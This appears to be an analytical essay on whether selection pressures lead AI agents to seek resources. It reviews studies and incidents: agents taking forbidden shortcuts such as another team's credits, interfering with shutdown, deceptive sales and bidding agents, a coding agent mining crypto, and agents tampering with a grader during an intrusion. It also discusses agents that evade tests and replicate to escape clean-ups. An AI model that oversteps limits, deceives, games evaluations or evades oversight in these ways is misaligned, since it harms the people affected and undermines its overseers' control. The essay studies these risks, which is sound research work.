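| Why the system gathers money | Its predecessors with this setting survived | It values money for its own sake | Money helps with its current goal |
| Can it find new ways to get money? | Only by accidental change | Yes, if it can plan | Yes |
| What happens if money stops being useful? | It carries on until rivals displace it | It carries on | It stops |

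The middle column corresponds to hunger in Rayo and Robson's account. A planner with such a desire would be the hardest of the three to restrain, because it could look for ways around a cap and the desire would remain after its task ended.

A 20-number controller is far from fitting either of the last two columns because it has no model of what food does and cannot compare plans. A language model has already learned from text what money is for, so selection might only need to change its goal. Suppose a company runs twenty purchasing agents with slightly different prompts, and every quarter it copies the prompts of the agents with the largest cash balances. If one prompt happens to include the words "build up reserves where possible", the company will spread that sentence, perhaps without noticing. Agents that receive it will start to pursue cash, using planning ability they already had. If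 the company instead copied the agents with the lowest cost per completed order, the same sentence would make a prompt less likely to be copied.

This could lead fairly directly from a system being selected for holding money to its pursuing money as a goal, but nobody appears to have run this experiment. Researchers have come closer to testing whether existing agents take resources when doing so would help with a task.

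### Agents with a forbidden shortcut

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten language models seven office-like computer tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that would usually help. In one, a team was about to run out of cloud-computing credits. The model could reduce the team's use and request an extension, or take another team's credits without the finance department's required approval. Shortcuts in other tasks included using a privileged account, interfering with a shutdown and saving hidden notes for later sessions.

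Every model attempted every task three times under each of eight conditions, for 1,680 runs. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1 per cent. The table gives the number of these runs in each condition, calculated from the reported differences and the total.

| Condition | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure available | 4 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
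| The same, with success described as critical | 4 |
| The same, with critical and existential stakes | 3 |
| Policy on the shortcut left vague | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |

The comparison between useful and useless shortcuts is like the ravens' bottle-cap test, in which the experimenter changes what an action leads to. Agents took a permitted shortcut 17 times when it helped with the task and once when it didn't. The difference fits instrumental reasoning, whereas agents with a general liking for credits or privileged accounts should have taken them in both conditions. A review confirmed that 83 of the 86 cases were attempts to complete the task, and in 74 of those the agent had tried the official procedure first.

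The behaviour of one agent, GLM-5.1, closely matches the computing example. It had reduced its team's usage but was still 500 credits short, so it transferred 500 from another team. This broke the rule, but the agent took only what the task required. In the same situation, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

Being good at the tasks didn't determine whether a model took shortcuts. When the official procedure was available, the models completed almost 99 per cent of runs. Yet two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 shortcuts, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none. Companies that select for competence at this kind of work could therefore end up with a model that takes shortcuts or one that doesn't.

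Blocking the official procedure had by far the largest effect, though the size depends on how the researchers blocked it in these tasks. The effect was fairly easy to reduce. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues repeated the blocked condition on the three tasks with the most shortcuts, and the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding the agent of the policy, stating the limit in the prompt, and giving the agent an approved way to report that it was stuck each reduced this to 4 of 18.

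### What prompts bring out

Reinforcement learning might make models more inclined to pursue instrumental goals, because it rewards results. To test this, Yufei He and colleagues built InstrumentalEval in 2025, a set of written scenarios in which a model can propose actions such as avoiding shutdown, copying itself or gaining extra privileges.

Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, measured how much a short addition to the prompt changed the answers to the 76 scenarios. One addition encouraged the model to minimize disruptions and keep control of the resources it needed. The other prohibited deception, resisting shutdown and similar actions. With the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 Instruct model, 82 per cent of answers were instrumental under the first addition and 3 per cent under the second.

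The 82 per cent mostly measures how well the model followed instructions, since the prompt asked for something close to the behaviour that counted as instrumental. The experiment had no condition without either addition to the prompt, so it doesn't show what the model would do by default. The effect of reinforcement is also unclear from the results. Under the encouraging prompt, the version of Qwen3 trained for longer reasoning gave more instrumental answers than the Instruct version at 4 billion parameters (82 per cent against 72), but fewer at 30 billion (73 against 82). The models only described what they would do and didn't acquire anything.

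Survival games let language models act on such ideas, but only in a simulation. Masumori and Ikegami designed one such game for *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025). Its agents use energy every turn and die when they run out. They can collect food, share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The agents receive these rules but no instruction to survive.

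In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials and two Gemini models in 50 per cent, while the other five models, including both Claude models, never attacked. When Masumori and Ikegami added a sentence telling the agents that they were players in a simulation game, GPT-4o's rate fell to 17 per cent. These percentages are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests six trials per model. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five trials without the added sentence and in one with it, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

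In a richer world with a limit on reproduction, GPT-4.1-mini agents settled down once they had plenty of energy, but GPT-4o agents kept exploring. This is only a hint that models given the same instructions can stop seeking resources at different points, because exploring isn't the same as hoarding.

Another test sent the agents to fetch treasure. GPT-4o always went when the path was safe, but only a third of the time when the path crossed lethal poison. Masumori and Ikegami interpret this as putting survival before the task. A simpler explanation is that an agent must survive to collect the treasure, so turning back didn't necessarily sacrifice anything. The models that always entered the poison probably died on the way, since they advanced only about 7 squares on average, roughly half as far as on the safe path.

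*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026) describes a second survival game, in which a Claude model behaved very differently. Sixteen agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet attacked one another 76 times in one game and 85 times in another, even though they needed few resources to stay alive. They made no attacks in the one game where they competed to reproduce. That game also had a smaller map, fewer turns and different available actions, so competition for mates may not explain the lack of attacks. Claude models were peaceful in the first survival game, which suggests that a game's rules can matter as much as which company trained the model.

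Neither game tests competitive selection, although agents reproduce in both. In the first, all the agents in a population use the same model and the same instructions, so selection has little variation to act on. In the second, offspring inherit attributes such as strength and speed, but the decision-making model stays the same and no strategies pass from one game to the next. Masumori and Ikegami attribute the survival behaviour to human writing, which is full of reasoning about how to stay alive.

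### Winning customers by misleading them

Other experiments do keep the behaviour that wins, but winning means getting somebody's approval. Deception and influence change what people believe or do, which is different from acquiring resources that the system can use later. A lie can lead to acquisition, for example by winning a contract, but a model can become more deceptive without gaining or seeking anything for itself.

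In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social-media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated readers chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most readers preferred. A second method, whose results are in the table, also trained the model to predict the readers' comments. Extra wins are the percentage points by which the trained model's win rate against the untrained model exceeded 50%.

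| Model and task | Extra wins | Harmful content measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

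Harmful content increased in five of the six rows, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. But the models don't seem to have needed deception for every gain. Llama became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation, and Qwen misrepresented products more often without selling much more. The abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14 per cent increase in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods.

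The gains in persuasion carried over from simulated readers to real people, who chose the trained Llama model's product description over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons. This is fairly good evidence that training a model on whatever wins customers can change it in ways nobody requested. It is not evidence of resource seeking, because the models received none of the proceeds and handled each message as a separate job.

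Bidding for contracts is closer to acquiring resources. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two agents with different private strengths and weaknesses bid for a job, and a client agent chose between them based on what they said. Afterwards, an agent could study the exchange and rewrite its own strategy. The study covered six models and 50 scenarios. When the instructions didn't mention deception, GPT-5's success rate rose from 6 to 48 per cent after it rewrote its strategy, and the share of its turns containing a deceptive claim rose from 64 to 78 per cent. Grok-4's success rate rose from 10 to 40 per cent, and its share of deceptive turns rose from 36 to 48 per cent.

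Ying and colleagues describe this as a drift into deception and call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rare alternatives can't displace once it is common. The experiment doesn't establish that, because each agent rewrote its strategy only once and successful agents didn't replace unsuccessful ones. Even before any rewriting, every model told at least one falsehood in 84 to 94 per cent of sessions, so the agents were hardly honest at the start.

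Agents could also win when told to aim for honest strategies. Gemini won every contract under this instruction, although about 40 per cent of its turns still contained something deceptive. In nine new scenarios, strategies that Qwen had developed under the same instruction won 67 per cent of the time, compared with 11 to 22 per cent for agents that had not revised their strategies. Qwen's strategies aimed at deception won all nine. But the client never found out who had lied. A real buyer would eventually see the finished work and might not hire the same bidder again, so deception could be less profitable over a series of contracts.

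### ROME and the Hugging Face intrusion

An incident during the training of ROME, a coding agent, looks more like acquisition. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that a research team affiliated with Alibaba found the agent trying to mine cryptocurrency, which turns computing power into money. Nobody had asked it to, and the attempt triggered internal security alarms. Cointelegraph's *AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining during training, researchers say* reports that the agent diverted processors meant for training. According to heise online's *AI agent secretly mines cryptocurrency during training*, the researchers rule out an injected instruction or other manipulation.

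Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connects the case with warnings about instrumental convergence. The case is an example of this only if the agent mined because it expected the money to help with some goal. Mining might instead have indirectly raised its training score. Or the agent might have tried many commands and reproduced a familiar pattern from its training text, which probably included instructions for mining.

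The reports fit the last possibility somewhat better than steady reinforcement. If training had been rewarding the mining, the attempts should have become more frequent, but the team said violations recurred with "no clear temporal pattern". The team attributes the behaviour to exploration during reinforcement learning. Exploration can explain why an agent tries something unusual, but not why it would settle on mining. To find the cause, researchers could compare the training rewards of runs with and without mining, and check whether the agent ever tried to spend what it earned.

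*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) summarizes the published investigations of a much larger incident in July 2026. OpenAI placed about 1,200 agents in separate computing environments and gave each a cybersecurity task. The agents found a shared software registry, used it as a message board, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then took part in an intrusion into the production systems of Hugging Face, the model repository. METR, which investigated independently, found that much of the activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded the agents.

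Access to another company's computers is a resource, so the intrusion was resource seeking in the broad sense, but its apparent purpose was narrow. An agent trying to score well on one test could have a strong reason to get information about the scorer but no use for money or for access to Hugging Face the following week. The investigation also recorded refusals and restraint, and about 500 agents did not join the intrusion.

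Brennan and colleagues say these observations from July don't establish how the agents acquired their behaviour. Training might have rewarded earlier attempts to manipulate graders, or the agents might have worked out the value of the scorer for the first time during the evaluation. Distinguishing the two would require records of how earlier versions behaved and what their training rewarded.

Brennan and colleagues also model selection in such a setting. An environment that rewards only completed tasks favours a lineage of agents that always puts the task before the rules. Suppose that lineage then moves to an environment that has a one-in-five chance of rewarding rule-following instead in each generation, and that copies only the agents that did the rewarded thing. The lineage disappears the first time rule-following is rewarded, so it has an 11 per cent chance of lasting ten generations.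 In this model, selection can therefore favour ignoring rules even if no agent wants resources, but only while the environment continues to reward tasks alone.

### Narrow goals, human text and lasting drives

Sceptics can explain nearly all of these results without assuming that any system has a lasting drive to gather resources. A narrow goal can explain why the agent took exactly 500 credits, as well as the interest in the scorer. The behaviour in the survival games could be imitation of human writing, since the training data includes thousands of stories about how characters behave when resources are scarce. Hoscilowicz does not infer drives from instrumental answers at all, because several incompatible accounts of what happens inside a model could fit the same outputs.

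The sceptics seem to be right about these experiments, though some of their arguments are weaker than others. A sentence in the prompt can remove instrumental behaviour, but this is weak evidence against instrumental reasoning, because a planner that follows its instructions should change its plans when the instructions change. It is stronger evidence against a built-in desire, which should survive at least some changes of instruction.

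The useless shortcut is better evidence for the sceptics, because agents almost never took what they didn't need. But most of these studies had little chance of detecting a lasting drive, since the agents couldn't carry anything over to a later task. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' task with the hidden notes is a partial exception, because the notes could have been useful in later sessions. That task was one of four that together produced only 13 of the 86 shortcuts.

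The human-text explanation also leaves open whether selection favors hoarding. If agents that hoard stay in business longer, companies may copy them whether the tendency first came from a novel, a prompt or an accident. Even narrow goals can cause serious harm, as the intrusion at Hugging Face showed.

An agent with narrow goals might also keep gathering resources if its owner keeps giving it new tasks and lets it keep the proceeds. Researchers could test this with purchasing agents that carry a cash balance from one order to the next. One group of companies would copy the agents with the largest balances, and another would copy those with the lowest cost per order. After many rounds, the researchers would give every agent the same small order, with no further use for money. If the agents from the first group still gathered cash, selection would have produced a tendency to gather resources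 that outlasts the plan for any one task.

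## How human control of copying changes what is selected

Whether purchasing agents come to hoard cash may depend on which ones companies choose to copy. Researchers disagree about how much that choice protects people.

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks set out the pessimistic case in 2023. He argued that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, because companies and governments adopt the agents that are most effective against their rivals and let those agents make more and more decisions. Hendrycks expected the agents to deceive people, seek power and observe few moral limits. Unselfish behaviour in nature mostly evolves when it helps relatives or partners who return the favour, and he doubted that either condition would hold for AI systems far more capable than people.

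Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They count an AI as selfish if its own continued existence is among its unconditional goals, whatever its designers want. Competition favours effective agents, but selfish ones only if selfishness is linked to something buyers reward.

### Wild and domesticated selection

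Lewontin's conditions apply to both wolves in a forest and dogs in a breeder's kennel. To distinguish such cases, Boudry and Friederich use Godfrey-Smith's 2009 framework, which places evolving populations in a *Darwinian space*. Its dimensions measure how closely a population resembles a textbook case of natural selection. One dimension is how faithfully parents pass on their traits, and another is how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because they copy themselves but hardly vary.

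AI development differs from the textbook case on several dimensions.

| Dimension | Textbook natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Where traits come from | A few parents | Parents, rivals and older products |
| Size of each change | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Source of new variants | Random mutation and recombination | Often engineers with some idea of the effect |
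| What decides which variants survive | Conditions that nobody chose | Criteria that people chose |

Boudry and Friederich consider the last row the most important, because a person with foresight can reject a trait that blind selection would have kept. They compare AI development to domestication, which biologists usually define as human control over an animal's reproduction. House cats hardly meet this definition, since most choose their own mates, but current AI models do because developers decide which ones to build and release.

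Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing the aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. But they have also bred fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for lethality. A domesticated system's traits therefore depend on what its breeders want, and the system may still be dangerous.

Boudry and Friederich use the history of aviation to answer the objection that competition might produce a selfish AI even if no company wanted one. Competing airlines made flying safer because passengers cared about safety, regulators enforced standards, and accidents were expensive for the airline. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, legal settlements over the airline's security failures contributed to its bankruptcy.

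The comparison with airlines fits some AI products better than others. Airline passengers bear the risk themselves, so they consider it when choosing an airline. A company that buys an AI purchasing agent may never learn that the agent misled a supplier, and may even profit from the deception. Boudry and Friederich also concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it can fail in many more ways and engineers understand it less well. They see no reason why these difficulties should favour selfishness in particular.

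### Breeders and ecosystems

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels were more worried in their 2026 paper on "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). According to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish human-controlled breeder scenarios from open ecosystem scenarios, which largely correspond to domesticated and feral AI.

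The two sides disagree about how close current methods are to an ecosystem. Müller and colleagues thought techniques such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a language model rewrites the code of an agent from an archive and then tests the new version, were "edging closer" to one. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people wrote the coding tests that largely decide which agents have offspring, so this is still breeding. He contrasts it with Tierra, a sealed digital world in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites and deception evolved there without anyone selecting for them.

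Müller and colleagues also objected to the analogy with farm animals. Breeders selected for traits such as fur colour or milk yield, which hardly affect how easy an animal is to control. Developers select AI for cognitive capacity, which narrows the cognitive gap that lets humans stay in control. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. His example shows that skill doesn't automatically bring a desire to escape, but chess programs can only choose moves on a board. A purchasing agent can send money and write to people, so greater skill gives it more ways around a restriction.

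Another objection was that no single breeder is in charge, because many people now modify and copy AI models that companies have released. Boudry points out that thousands of people bred medieval crops and dogs independently. He thinks this variety of breeders makes it less likely that all AI systems will evolve the same undesirable traits. But that depends on whether the breeders want different things. If every buyer in the office-supplies market counts only completed orders, they will all select in the same direction, even if there are thousands of them acting independently.

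### Faults that breeders can't see

PNAS published a short version of Boudry's objections as a commentary, followed by *Reply to Boudry* by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026). They argue that breeding can go wrong even if humans keep control, because people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their outward behaviour, or *phenotype*. Tests of behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures.

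Suppose a purchasing agent does something disastrous on one order in 10,000. A company that tests it on 1,000 orders has less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing the fault, and would need about 30,000 test orders for a 95 per cent chance. If the company releases the agent after the shorter test, the agent will cause about 100 disasters over a million customer orders.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry agrees that this carries some risk, but replies that dog breeders also judged animals by their outward traits for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. The comparison understates the problem for AI. A puppy with a dangerous temper can bite only the people it meets, and its siblings may be gentle. If a model has a rare fault, every exact copy has it too, and a company can install those copies in thousands of businesses.

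Boudry and his critics also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues say that deception gives an AI leverage over people whether it evolved or came from ordinary training. Boudry thinks that language models produce only the appearance of deception, because they have no interests that deception could serve. A moth with false eyespots leaves more offspring if they fool predators, but he argues that a deployed model's future doesn't depend on fooling anyone. He quotes Drexler, who similarly holds that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems that have to survive.

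Drexler's description fits training runs, but developers also choose among finished models, and customers choose among products. If a model wins customers by misleading them, its developer has a reason to make more copies of it and to train the next version the same way. The number of copies then depends on the deception, even though no individual model stands to gain or lose anything.

### When selection favours helping people

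*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models when selection would favour AI systems that help people even though helping means the systems are copied less. In 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen had asked people who warned of AI catastrophe to put their argument into a formal model, and this model covers part of that argument.

The individuals in the model are *instances*, each a fixed amount of computing power. Instances with the same inherited policy, such as those in one family of models, form a *lineage*. In each cycle of training and deployment, an *aligned* instance uses a fraction c of its resources on a service to humans, while a *self-directed* one uses all of its resources to make more copies. Selection acts on the share of a lineage's instances that are aligned. The instances don't need to plan or to reason about human welfare.

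Self-directed instances leave more copies in a normal cycle. But with probability p, a failure strikes the whole lineage at once, perhaps because all its instances depend on the same faulty infrastructure. Humans then restore each aligned instance with probability s and each self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they target their help. If people help only after failures, selection favours an aligned share of

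p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h)/(2s − 1)

The share is zero if this number is negative and one if it is above one. The formula applies when s is above one-half, because helping has no advantage if people restore both kinds equally often. The variable h is the lineage's capacity to restore itself relative to the human capacity to restore it.

The table gives the favoured share, assuming failures occur in one cycle in 50 (p = 0.02) and helping takes a tenth of an instance's resources (c = 0.10).

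| Accuracy of human targeting (s) | Aligned share if the lineage can't restore itself (h = 0) | Aligned share if it has a tenth of the human capacity (h = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% |
| 90% | 8% | 0% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% |

Even with perfect targeting, selection favours a mix of instances that help and instances that don't, because helping works like insurance. A lineage that can't restore itself and has one failure in 50 cycles is wiped out if none of its instances help. If all of them help, it survives but loses a tenth of its growth in each of the other 49 cycles. If a fifth of them help, it ends up about 13 times as large as it would if they all did.

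When the lineage can't restore itself, selection favours some alignment only if targeting is more than about 85.5 per cent accurate. With h = 0.1, the threshold rises to about 92.6 per cent. Once h reaches about 0.20, selection doesn't favour any alignment, no matter how accurate the targeting is.

The value of mixing depends on instances choosing independently, which copies of the same model probably don't do, since they tend to behave alike. If all the instances in a lineage acted together, mixing would no longer help, and the same payoffs would favour alignment only with targeting above about 99.4 per cent.

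People can make selection favour alignment much more strongly by also rewarding helpful systems in normal cycles. If they identify helpful systems with 90 per cent accuracy, a reward worth an eighth of an instance's normal output is enough for selection to favour full alignment. These rewards fit commercial AI better than rescue after a failure, because customers regularly pay for help. But customers also have to judge accurately which systems helped them.

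Alignment could disappear if lineages became able to restore themselves with fewer resources, or if AI became so common that people could restore only a small share of it. It could also disappear if people stopped evaluating AI carefully, since evaluation takes effort and others share the benefits. Lo and Zhao add that strong penalties can backfire when evaluation is imperfect, because lineages may do better by only appearing aligned or by evading control.

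The model's thresholds aren't estimates for real AI systems, because nobody has measured p, c or s for any of them. The model also leaves out planning. An agent that could predict a failure might start helping people just before the failure, and people who judged only its recent behaviour would restore it.

### Two release decisions

Boudry considers sycophancy a sign of domestication, since companies, regulators and consumers all push AI to be obedient and agreeable. The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI had chosen partly by user approval, is a useful test of this view. The flattery wasn't a sign of an AI escaping human control, but the users who approved of it were poor judges of what was good for them, so human choice favoured a trait that OpenAI did not want.

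Darwin used the term *unconscious selection* for cases where people favour certain animals and so change the breed without intending to. It lies between deliberate breeding and selection in the wild. In Lo and Zhao's model, the equivalent is low targeting accuracy, because the people handing out rewards can't reliably tell helpful systems from agreeable ones.

Control of copying did let OpenAI start correcting the mistake within days. It could act that quickly because flattery is common and easy to recognise. If the model had given dangerous advice in one conversation in a million, OpenAI could have taken much longer to notice.

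In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI acted as Boudry and Friederich would expect a breeder to act, withholding a capable model because of its behaviour despite strong commercial competition.

The decision came two months after the Hugging Face intrusion, when OpenAI had unusually strong reasons to be careful, so other companies might not act the same way. Unlike killing an aggressive dog, shelving a model may still let its traits reach later products, because the company can keep the model's parameters, train it further or use its output to train a successor.

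### Selecting for docility and planning together

A breeder can select for two traits at once if some individuals have both and the breeder can recognise them. Some AI systems appear to be both capable and obedient. In the tests with forbidden shortcuts, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 completed long office tasks without taking any. They may behave differently in other settings, but the result is evidence against the claim that capable agents must be disobedient.

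*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives a reason to expect the two traits to go together. Living things have to maintain themselves or die, so natural selection gave them internal drives to find resources and avoid danger. Language models produce output for people, and their goals come from users' prompts. A planner of this kind could pursue a customer's goal without having any of its own. But a customer can also give it an open-ended goal, such as making as much money as possible, and pursuing that goal gives it a reason to gather resources.

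Planning can also make it harder to tell which agents are docile. Suppose a company tests 20 purchasing agents, all good planners, of which 10 respect their spending limits. The test rejects nine of the other 10, but the last one passes because it recognises that it is being tested. The company then copies agents in proportion to the work they complete. If the undetected agent completes 10 per cent more work than each docile agent by ignoring its limits, it and its copies will outnumber the docile agents after 25 rounds.

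Boudry and Friederich doubt that deception would spread like this. An agent that hides its selfishness must already be selfish, they argue, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They add that designers would have to miss the problem for many generations. They are right that deception alone doesn't explain the origin of selfishness, but the agent in this example needs no wish to survive. It might break its spending limit only to complete the order, and hide this because a failed test would stop it from completing the next one. Over 25 rounds, someone who checked the accounts would probably notice the overspending, but someone who checked only whether orders arrived might not.

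Planning and docility can therefore spread together as long as buyers reward both and run some checks that the agent can't easily anticipate. If a company looks only at results, it may select for planning without selecting for docility.

### If agents control their own copying

Selection would work very differently if agents could copy themselves without permission. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems replicated without being explicitly prompted to, and others in which they copied themselves to new machines by exploiting security flaws. They acknowledge that these abilities did not evolve. Copying alone also doesn't meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection.

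Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking for five properties that together could let a deployment evolve:

- It can copy itself or start new instances.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions.
- It can change them, for example by rewriting or retraining.
- Something such as revenue, test scores or survival favours some versions over others.
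- It has access to browsers, cloud computers or other parts of the outside world.

A purchasing agent that rewrites its own prompt and keeps the change already has some of these properties. If it could also use its earnings to rent a server and start a copy there, it might have all five. The number of copies would depend on how much money each agent kept for rent, and customers would matter only as a source of income. The cash reserve that once helped a service survive late payments would now pay directly for new copies.

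Selection under these conditions could favour resource seeking without planning. *Magyar kutatók szerint hamarosan megjelenhet az evolúcióra képes mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), a report on the PNAS paper in the Hungarian newspaper Magyar Nemzet, repeats the paper's example of the rabies virus, a very simple organism that manipulates the mammals it infects. A script that spent all its income on new servers could also spread without planning. Planning would help an agent find cheaper servers or avoid detection, but selection would favour it only if those benefits outweighed the extra computing.

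Boudry and Friederich suggest that very capable agents might direct their own evolution according to explicit criteria instead of leaving it to blind selection. If agents judged their variants by a faulty measure, natural selection might eventually correct the error, but possibly only slowly, as Lo and Zhao find in their companion paper. Where agents control copying, that correction would favour whatever leaves the most copies, which may not be what people wanted.

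Attempts to remove such agents would also exert selection, as antibiotics do on bacteria. Suppose a million copies are running and 100 of them are good at hiding. Each clean-up removes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies but only half of those that hide well. If nothing reproduces in between, about 14 copies remain after three clean-ups, and all but one or two of them are good at hiding. Defenders could remove these too if they acted faster than the survivors copied themselves. Otherwise the population would grow back to a million, and nearly all the copies would be good at hiding.

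Boudry agrees that a feral population would be very hard to eradicate, but expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. Feral agents might also be less able to thrive in the wild at first. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of domesticated species that return to the wild, notes that domestication can have this effect on organisms. One reader of Boudry's post comments that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. An agent bred for obedience might also stay fairly docile at first. But an agent that can edit its own prompt might remove an instruction to obey in a single step, whereas dogs need many generations to lose such traits.

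Both sides of the PNAS exchange want to ban the release of self-replicating agents. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institution, summarises the original paper as recommending that human control of AI reproduction be centralised and "absolute and complete". Rana and Singh suggest narrower rules that an auditor could check, such as requiring human approval to rent cloud computers and recording each agent's ancestors, including its prompts, memories and tools.
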